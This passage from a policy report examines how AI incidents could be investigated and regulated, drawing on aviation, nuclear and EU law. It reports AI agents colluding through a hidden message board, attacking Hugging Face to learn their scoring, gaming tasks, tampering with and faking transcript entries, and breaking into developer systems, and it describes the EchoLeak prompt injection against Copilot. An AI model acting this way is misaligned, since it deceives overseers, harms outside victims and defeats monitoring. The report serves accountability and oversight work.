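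The framework's own example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. The software around the model did not filter out the instructions (a system factor), and Copilot had access to an inbox that outsiders could write to (a contextual factor). The cognitive error is less clear. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a user's request, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and complied anyway. The two errors would need different fixes, but the public advisories contain too little information to show which one occurred.

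An agent's written reasoning could help, but it does not always reflect what produced the action. Investigators should treat it like a witness statement and compare it with the other records.

The framework does not cover managers' decisions well enough. It draws on an aviation method, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels of cause. Two of them, organisational influences and unsafe supervision, cover what companies and supervisors do. The AI framework has no separate category for a decision such as resuming a test after a warning, so investigators should add one.

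### How aviation investigates accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for air accident investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. The only purpose of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, whose approvals and inspections may have contributed to the accident. A preliminary report is due within 30 days, and the final report within a year if possible.

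In the United States, the NTSB does this work. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, and its investigations of major accidents usually go like this:

1. Investigators travel to the site and take custody of the wreckage and recorders. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents.
2. The lead investigator names the parties. The FAA takes part by law, and the airline, the manufacturer and the unions usually join.
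3. The parties lend technical specialists to working groups that NTSB staff lead. Lawyers and insurers may not represent them.
4. The groups establish the facts, and the board publishes them.
5. NTSB staff analyse the facts without the parties, who may submit their own proposed conclusions.
6. The board's five members vote on the probable cause and on recommendations.

Nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although courts can admit the investigators' factual findings. The board's recommendations are not binding, so it can propose expensive changes and the regulator must decide whether they are worth the cost.

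The NTSB relies on the parties to an investigation because the people who know an aircraft best work for the company that built it, but they also have an employer to protect. In June 2024 the NTSB stopped sharing its investigative information with Boeing in the Alaska Airlines case because the company had given reporters unreleased details and its own view of the cause. Boeing remained a party, and the board could punish it without losing access to the evidence. Someone investigating an AI incident who needs the company's permission to see evidence cannot punish the company without risking that access.

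### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The closest AI equivalent so far is the investigation by Wijk and Cotra, who work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days at its offices over three visits, and published their report on 26 August. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

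| | NTSB | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to investigate | The board | OpenAI had to agree |
| Scope | The board sets it | Seven agreed questions about an 18-day period that OpenAI chose |
| Evidence | Custody and subpoenas | Data that OpenAI supplied, some of it on request |
| The company's part | Helps to establish facts, stays out of the analysis | Supplied data, answered questions and commented on the draft |
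| Publication | The board decides | OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that it had |

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had built a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored their test. Early accounts had said they were looking for the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had already found a way to get the correct answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI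 used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks without attacking anyone.

The table sorts the causes into the framework's three kinds, plus the missing one.

| Kind of cause | What contributed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some cases, according to one of its researchers | How far training produced the behaviour |
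| Context | An estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible, and the agents shared software through which they could find one another | Whether the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off would have stopped the attack |
| Cognitive errors | Agents believed in a check that did not exist, and joined an attack they recognised as outside their task | How far their written reasoning reflects what drove them |
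| Company decisions | OpenAI resumed the tests after the July warning | Why the company did not understand the warning signs sooner |

Most of the open points were outside the agreed scope, as were OpenAI's planned corrections and any wider pattern of similar incidents. The investigators could not test their explanations on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also did not examine the days after 13 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. The complaint about scope is more serious, because a larger team with the same seven questions would still have left out the training and the management decisions.

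OpenAI also limited what the investigators could publish. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but the company let them publish only 30 word for word. It also removed some figures and details about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

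They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this because an airline cannot stop it from investigating the next crash.

OpenAI also ran its own inquiry. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR's team did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims, so the two accounts provide only partly independent confirmation of each other.

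### Working out which agent did what

Investigators usually want to connect each action to whoever took it, which is difficult with hundreds of copies of one model. The agents on the message board chose their own names, and two agents with the same task had almost identical names. Wijk and colleagues at first thought part of those names referred to a stage in a project, and found out only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the team estimated the times and then tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

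Even a perfect log would not have identified a single culprit. One agent passed its notes to a successor, which sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled, nine had received work that traced back to that successor. The federal definition of a control incident is also hard to apply here, because it depends on whether an operator or an attacker instructed the agent, and another agent is neither. Knowing how the agents could find one another is more useful for preventing a repeat than knowing which one posted first.

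The logs may be wrong. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, where the record showed one command but the computer had run another. The fakes the team found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system holding the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages before OpenAI copied them.

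A developer can reduce this risk by storing logs where the agents cannot reach them. Investigators can also compare the developer's logs with those of victims and cloud providers, which the agents would have to alter separately. METR's team had OpenAI's data but relied on published timelines for some technical details of the intrusion. A public body with subpoena powers could collect private logs from every company involved.

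A company's choice of records can mislead an investigator even if nobody alters the records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, the company provided 1,196 from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Any investigator who has to accept a company's selection could use this check.

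Reading the transcripts was harder, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The team gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model. It sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies from the model but were not confident that they would have caught one. A second team using another company's model could have checked the results.

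### Proposals for a standing board

CSET wants a public body to investigate AI incidents, and several bills in Congress would create a federal board to do so. None had become law by early December 2026.

*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's bill, which follows the NTSB most closely. The board would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. It could subpoena witnesses, would employ its own engineers and forensic experts, and would not assign legal fault. It would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses and weaknesses in the AI supply chain. This remit fits the 2026 breaches poorly. The board might have had to treat the breach of Hugging Face, a private company, as a supply-chain matter, and could have lacked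 any basis to investigate the breach of the Medicare portal, which belongs to a foreign government. A bill modelled on aviation should also let the board investigate when the developer is American, wherever the victim is.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) proposes a board under the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NIST. NIST helped write the federal guidance on AI incidents, so if that guidance contributed to a failure, the board would be investigating its own department, which Annex 13 is meant to prevent. A bipartisan bill from November would create a joint board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

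In 2021 a US executive order set up a similar body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, to investigate complex failures and draw recommendations from them (DFRLab, *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). The board had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it published a severe account of Microsoft's security failings. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. Four Democratic senators later asked for the board's return, according to ExecutiveGov. An AI board created by executive order could end the same way, which is a good reason to create it by statute.

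### Objections to a board

Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise in frontier models but should not hold equity in the company they assess. Few people meet both conditions. A board could partly solve this by using the NTSB's party system, in which it borrows a developer's engineers to establish the facts but excludes them from the analysis. It would still need enough staff of its own to notice when those engineers leave something out, and a budget for computing power. METR's team worked about 18 person-days on site, and its model use, at $400,000, probably cost far more than its time.

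Sensitive content is a better reason to limit publication than to limit access. Published details of an attack could help other attackers, and details of training could help competitors. Under US law, investigators can listen to cockpit recordings, but the public gets only an edited transcript. For AI, though, who does the editing matters more than the amount of access. In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. That report assessed the pace of research, not an incident, but a company could redact an account of its own failures in the same way. A public board could hear the company's objections and then decide for itself what to redact.

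The cause may also lie in training that nobody understands. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to produce the fault. But investigators can prevent a repeat without a complete explanation. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, the NTSB investigated for four years without establishing for certain what had ignited the vapour in the fuel tank. It recommended making the vapour less flammable, which would reduce the risk of another explosion whatever the ignition source. In the Hugging Face case, a board could have recommended removing impossible tasks and separating the agents without learning anything about their training.

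There may be too few serious cases to keep a board busy, though this concern has weakened since 2026, when agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all entered outside systems. Near misses would add to the workload. New institutions also need time to develop. Herr (2024), testifying to a Senate committee about the cyber board, pointed out that the first US body for investigating air accidents dates from the 1920s.

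### Cheaper options

A board can meet as needed instead of sitting permanently. The Department of Homeland Security's draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have had the board meet when the president or the department's secretary called it, or when two-thirds of its members voted to. The members' vote matters because politicians may prefer not to investigate a company they have praised. A board for AI incidents would need a small permanent staff to secure the logs before the members met.

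Accredited outside auditors would cost the public less. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Several developers have promised the White House that they will work with outside auditors or evaluators. Auditors could check before an incident that a company keeps usable logs and that its AI agents cannot alter them.

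Auditors are less suited to finding the cause of a serious incident if the company chooses them, pays them and controls what they publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A public body could correct much of this by accrediting auditors, choosing one for each case and collecting the fee from the company.

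For a country that cannot afford a board, the most useful first step would be to give the body that receives incident reports the legal power to order a company to preserve its records, and the power to appoint an outside expert whom the company must admit. The expert could come from a university, an auditor or another country's agency. If METR's team had been appointed this way, it could have asked OpenAI about the decision to resume the tests, whether or not the company wanted the question in scope.

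## Making decisions that companies must obey

An investigator can recommend that a developer remove impossible tasks from its tests, but the developer can ignore the advice unless an authority with legal power orders the change. Acting too early can take a useful system away from people who need it, while waiting too long lets the harm continue, so the authority has to decide how much it must know before it acts.

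### The range of orders

The table lists the main orders from mild to severe, with safeguards that seem reasonable for each. They draw on aviation, nuclear and EU law, but no single law contains all of them.

| Order | Proof | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | A reason to think it bears on an incident or on compliance | A deadline in the demand, in hours if records could disappear | To a court, while the company preserves the records |
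| Require a fix | A breach of the rules or a specific danger | Days or weeks, so that the company can propose another fix | To a separate official, then a court |
| Restrict use | Credible evidence of serious harm to come | A few days, or none in an emergency | A hearing within days if the order came first |
| Suspend | The same, plus a reason to think that a restriction would not be enough | The same | The same, and the order expires unless the authority renews it |
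| Withdraw for good | A completed investigation | Written findings and time to answer them | Full court review |
| Fine | Proof that the company broke a rule, at least through negligence | Written findings and time to answer them | Full court review of the facts and the amount |

A fine needs strong proof, even though people can keep using the system. It punishes past conduct, so the authority loses little by waiting until it is sure. A suspension prevents future harm, so it becomes less useful the longer the authority waits, but the authority can lift it if the facts turn out to be different.

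An authority should also choose the mildest order that removes the danger. In July 2026, an order to keep OpenAI's test agents offline could have protected Hugging Face without taking ChatGPT away from anyone.

### Orders that take effect before the hearing

Aviation regulators use airworthiness directives, which are binding instructions to inspect, repair or stop flying a type of aircraft. The FAA can issue one if it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. For AI, the requirement that other copies are likely to share the problem would be easy to meet, because every copy of a model version has the same weaknesses.

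The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and invites comments. In an emergency it skips that step and sends the directive to owners of the affected aircraft, who must obey once they receive it. Owners can propose another way to reach an acceptable level of safety, and they have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the directive.

The day after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft. Nobody yet knew why the panel had failed, but an inspection could show whether the panel on another aircraft was secure, so the FAA could let each aircraft fly again once it passed. The first returned to service about three weeks later.

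Nuclear orders work in a similar way. Under the US rule 10 CFR 2.202, the NRC can change, suspend or revoke a reactor's licence. The operator normally has at least 20 days to answer and request a hearing. But the order can take effect immediately if public health or safety requires it or the violation was wilful. The operator can then ask for a quick ruling that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".

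In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although there had been no accident. The plant stayed shut for about two years while its owner changed the management and retrained staff. An AI authority would need a similar power to act on a company's conduct, because a decision to resume a dangerous test can matter as much as any fault in the model.

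### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that only required airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. Other 737 MAXs kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

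In December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life, but the agency did not ground it. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day and the EU the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

The estimate of 15 crashes covered about 4,800 aircraft over several decades, but fewer than 400 were flying at the time. If each aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be roughly one per 10,000 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of another crash in the four months after the directive would be only about 1%. An official who trusted the estimate could therefore have thought it safe to wait for the software.

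But the estimate depended on how often pilots would cope with the fault, and there was very little evidence about that. One Lion Air crew had coped with it the day before the crash, but the next crew had not. The FAA could have set a date for grounding the aircraft if Boeing had not delivered the fix. That date might have fallen after March, but setting it would have made officials reconsider an assumption they had barely tested.

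Waiting looked safe here because exposure was low. AI authorities will rarely be in that position, because a developer can give a new model to millions of users in a day, whereas Boeing needed years to build its fleet.

### Cruise's permits

Driverless cars in California need permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can suspend those permits. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, the company met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video its officials saw at the meeting had ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging.

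The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board, so it could develop and demonstrate a fix. Within two days Cruise had stopped driverless service across the United States, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their software.

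The second reason would be useful in an AI law. An authority that cannot trust a company's account cannot reliably judge whether the system is safe, so a seriously misleading report should be enough for a short suspension, even before anyone has proved that the system is dangerous. The Cruise case also shows that enforcement is much easier when a company needs permission to operate. The DMV only had to take away a permit, whereas an authority without a licensing system has to justify a new prohibition.

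### What national authorities in the EU can order

The EU AI Act has no general licence for AI systems. Its orders follow product-safety law, and the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) describes the enforcement as a hybrid of national and central powers. European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the national procedure:

1. An authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
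2. If it does not, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority chooses the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days.
3. If the company does not take adequate action, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
4. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. The period is 30 days for AI practices that the Act bans outright.

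Companies normally have at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure. In an urgent case, the authority can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards, much as the FAA can.

The Article 79 procedure depends on finding a breach of the Act, but a system can be dangerous without breaching it. Article 82, which the legal site Springlex reproduces, lets the authority require the company to remove the risk even if the system complies with the Act.

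artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the procedure started to apply. But authorities can do little with it yet against high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed the requirements for them. The bans on certain practices and the transparency rules already apply. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice and 3% for most other breaches, and the law firm guide Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* notes that the calculation uses the turnover of the whole corporate group.

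The AI Office, rather than national authorities, enforces the bans and transparency rules when one company provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, and when AI is built into the largest online platforms (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A complaint about ChatGPT would therefore go to the AI Office, while one about a small firm's chatbot built on the same model would go to a national authority.

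### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office acts on behalf of the Commission, and its powers over general-purpose models start with requests for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". The Commission can therefore fine a developer for obstruction without first proving that its model was unsafe.

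If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and gives the Commission far more access than METR's team had at OpenAI. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, at every level available to the developer's own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing.

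The orders themselves come under European Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission can tell a developer to:

- comply with certain duties, such as those on documentation
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it at EU level
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one, deliberately or through negligence, can be fined. The AI Office can also talk to the developer before requesting a measure. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the matter. This is probably the quickest route when both sides agree on the problem, because the fix is designed by engineers who know the model.

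In an urgent case, the procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the evidence must point at first sight to an infringement (a prima facie finding). The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

This power has three weaknesses. The provision sets no expiry date, so an interim measure could last for months. It does not cover a dangerous model whose developer appears to have followed the rules. And it is unclear whether a developer can be fined for ignoring an interim measure, because the European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for ignoring a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. A developer might also argue in court that the Commission cannot give itself this power in a regulation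 about procedure.

Fines come with the strongest safeguards. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written answer and give access to the documents behind the findings. The amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Most of these powers suit products on the market better than experiments inside a company. Withdrawing a model would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, since the main model was never on sale. OpenAI needed to stop a test. The Commission could try to require this as a way to reduce risk, but only after an evaluation, or as an interim measure if it could show an apparent infringement.

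### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins.

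Euronews reported that month that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that its first requests to leading developers covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

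The inquiry had not reached formal proceedings by 6 December, five months after the Hugging Face breach, so the Commission had not ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to change anything. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Proceedings could open in December or January.

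Some of the delay arose because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August. It also has to overcome the Act's exemption for research. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument in court, it will have little power over the tests in which the 2026 break-ins happened.

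### What American authorities can order

The offices that receive incident reports under the state laws cannot order a developer to fix or suspend a model. In California, the attorney general can ask a court for penalties if a developer breaks the state's law.

US federal criminal law is a poor substitute. Fischer and Presta point out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted by itself. Chinese authorities have more direct powers. Under the country's 2023 rules on generative AI, they can order a correction and suspend the service if the provider refuses.

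State attorneys general can still use general consumer law. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Alabama is investigating OpenAI under its consumer protection laws, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*.

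On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The lawsuit alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and that its development of dangerous models is a public nuisance. Bonta called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It added that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The claims are still unproven.

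According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, surrender any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both entities, the penalty would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total much larger. Even so, an order to stop the alleged practices would probably matter more than the penalty, because it could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

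A court gives the company a full chance to defend itself, but the process is slow. Bonta filed the lawsuit four months after the breach, and a trial could take years. A judge can order changes before the trial ends if the state shows that it is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than acting.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, by the news outlet Transformer (2026), describes three proposals in Congress that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast a model's capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most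 of its measures would start only after 18 months. None of the proposals was law in early December. Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, so placing evaluators inside companies is more relevant to escapes during testing.

### The orders against Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, xAI's Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced sexualised images of women and, in some cases, children. Authorities in several countries reacted within weeks, mostly under laws on online content.

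| Date (2026) | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's technology ministry | Gives X 72 hours to report what it has done |
| 8 January | European Commission | Orders X to keep its records on Grok until the end of the year |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Block access to Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opens an investigation of X |
| 16 January | California's attorney general | Sends xAI a demand to stop |
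| 26 January | European Commission | Opens formal proceedings against X |

On 9 January, X limited image generation on its network to paying users, which reduced the number of images but did not fix the fault. On 14 January it said it had stopped all users from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company promised safeguards. Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images from Grok after the changes.

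The blocks were the first measures to restrict the system, and the broader fix followed within four days. They were probably not the only cause of the fix, since X was also under pressure from many governments, the press and its own users. The longer investigations were better suited to finding out whether the fix worked. In February, California was still pursuing its case (Hu and Dastin, 2026, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*).

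Officials could move quickly because anyone with an account could see the harm, and nobody had to prove how the model worked. But a block is crude, and this one cut off every use of Grok in two countries when the danger came from one feature. A block also would not stop people from using a model they had already downloaded.

### How sure an authority should be

An authority can err by stopping a safe system or by leaving a dangerous one running. Suppose an unnecessary order does harm C, a necessary one prevents harm H, and p is the probability that the danger is real. Acting is better on average when pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + H). If the harm from a missed danger is nine times the harm from a needless three-day suspension, the authority should act once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the danger is real.

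This is the best argument for letting an authority issue an order before it holds a hearing. If it had to be almost certain before acting, it would usually have to wait for more victims, as the FAA did with the MAX. The argument weakens the longer an order lasts, because C grows with every week that people go without the system.

Companies still have a good case for being heard early. First accounts of AI incidents can be wrong, as they were about what OpenAI's agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. An order based on those accounts could have required better protection for the test answers without addressing the real problem. The developer usually knows the system best, and an hour-long phone call can prevent an absurd order with little delay.

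An emergency power is also open to abuse. A government could suspend a company's model because of its politics or to help a rival, and even a temporary order can do lasting damage if customers leave. It would help to require written reasons, a prompt hearing before somebody who did not issue the order, and an expiry date. The US Food and Drug Administration must already offer a hearing within ten days when it orders a company to stop distributing a dangerous medical device.

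Compensation for mistaken orders would be fair to a company that had done nothing wrong, but officials who feared a large bill might wait too long to act. A reasonable compromise would limit compensation to orders that an authority issued without credible evidence or kept in force after the evidence had been discredited.

### Deciding the dosing case

In the invented hospital case, the head of the agency has until four in the afternoon to decide what to do about a tool that approves about two potentially fatal doses a day. Suspending it would leave pharmacists to check orders by hand, and they make mistakes too, so suspension helps only if they would let through fewer serious errors than the tool does.

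The tool's error rate is uncertain, ranging from 0.4 to 5.8 errors a day. The table shows the effect of suspending the tool for 72 hours. The last column assumes that every error rate seemed equally likely before pharmacists found the three errors, and that errors occur independently.

| Errors a day with manual checking | Expected effect over 72 hours | Range | Chance that suspension helps |
|---|---|---|---|
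| 1 | 3 fewer errors | From 2 more to 14 fewer | About 93% |
| 4 | 6 more errors | From 11 more to 5 fewer | About 15% |

Under both ranges, suspension could be the wrong choice. But the last column shows that the decision depends much more on the quality of manual checking than on the uncertainty about the tool. An agency that knew manual checking let through only one error a day could suspend the tool with some confidence, even after seeing just three errors.

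The agency does not know that by four o'clock, so instead of suspending the tool, it should require the hospitals to keep using it and have a pharmacist also check every order for 72 hours. A dangerous dose would then get through only if both the tool and the pharmacist missed it. If the pharmacists work as carefully as they would without the tool, this is at least as safe as suspending it, whichever figure for manual checking is right. People tend to check less carefully when a computer has approved something, so the pharmacists should decide before they see the tool's answer.

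That arrangement also produces the missing evidence. The hospitals would check 1.2 million orders in three days. If the tool kept making errors at the same rate, pharmacists would find about six more, bringing the total to nine in 1.8 million orders. The range for the tool would narrow to 0.9 to 3.8 errors a day. The tool would also catch most of the pharmacists' mistakes, about three in those three days if manual checking lets through one a day and about 12 if it lets through four. That difference would usually be large enough to see despite chance variation.

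The agency has to make a new decision about the tool, and it should schedule that decision for before the 72-hour order expires. Otherwise, a dangerous tool could return to unrestricted use because nobody had looked at the results. If the pharmacists are clearly better than the tool, the agency should suspend the tool until the developer has fixed it. If they are worse, the tool should stay on, with extra checks for any drug involved in the errors. If the evidence is still unclear, the agency could renew the order once, with written reasons.

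Ordinary procedures would be too slow for this case. If an EU authority used Article 79 and gave the developer the full 15 working days (three weeks), the tool would approve about 42 dangerous doses in the meantime. The authority could set a much shorter deadline, but it would first have to evaluate the tool. Until the Act's requirements for AI in medical devices apply, the authority would have to rely mainly on medical-device law, which already allows national authorities to restrict or recall a device.

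## Coordinating several authorities and countries

One agency has made every decision in the invented dosing case so far. Three more would be involved if an intruder had broken into the developer's servers, copied patient records and altered the drug data that the tool uses. A health regulator would then be responsible for the patients, a privacy regulator for the records, a cyber agency for the intrusion and an AI authority for the tool.

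The four authorities could give a developer incompatible instructions in one afternoon. The health regulator would want hospitals to check every order immediately. The cyber agency might want everything to look normal for a day so that it could watch the intruder. The privacy regulator would expect the hospitals to tell patients about the stolen records, which would alert the intruder. The AI authority would want the developer to copy the altered version before repairing it.

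### Who should lead

A single lead authority gives the company one body to deal with and makes clear who is responsible for a bad decision. EU data protection law has such an arrangement for cross-border cases, the "one-stop shop", which *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) contrasts with the AI Act's rules. The lead is the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base, so everyone depends on its speed and judgement. Ireland, which leads on Meta, opened an inquiry in 2020 into the company's transfers of personal data to the United States but did not propose a fine. In 2023 the board of EU data protection authorities overruled it, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

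A standing committee brings together all the relevant expertise. The UK's regulators for competition, finance, privacy and communications have cooperated on digital services in this way. But a committee is slow in an emergency, because its members have no common superior and can only try to persuade one another. The EU's AI board has one representative per country, and Marcelin notes that researchers consider its tasks limited to advice and coordination.

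The third option is for each authority to act alone and share its files. This protects the public if one authority is slow or reluctant to act, and it suits regulators that must be independent by law, such as EU data protection authorities. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. Other EU authorities joined a task force to exchange information. Italy let the service return four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks. Acting alone got quick results, but people in France could meanwhile use a service that Italy considered unlawful.

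A single lead seems best for an emergency, provided the law specifies in advance who that is. The US cyber response plan names a separate leader for each task, but CISA (2025) cautions that the plan cannot be a step-by-step manual because every incident is different. Somebody still has to decide what to do when two tasks conflict.

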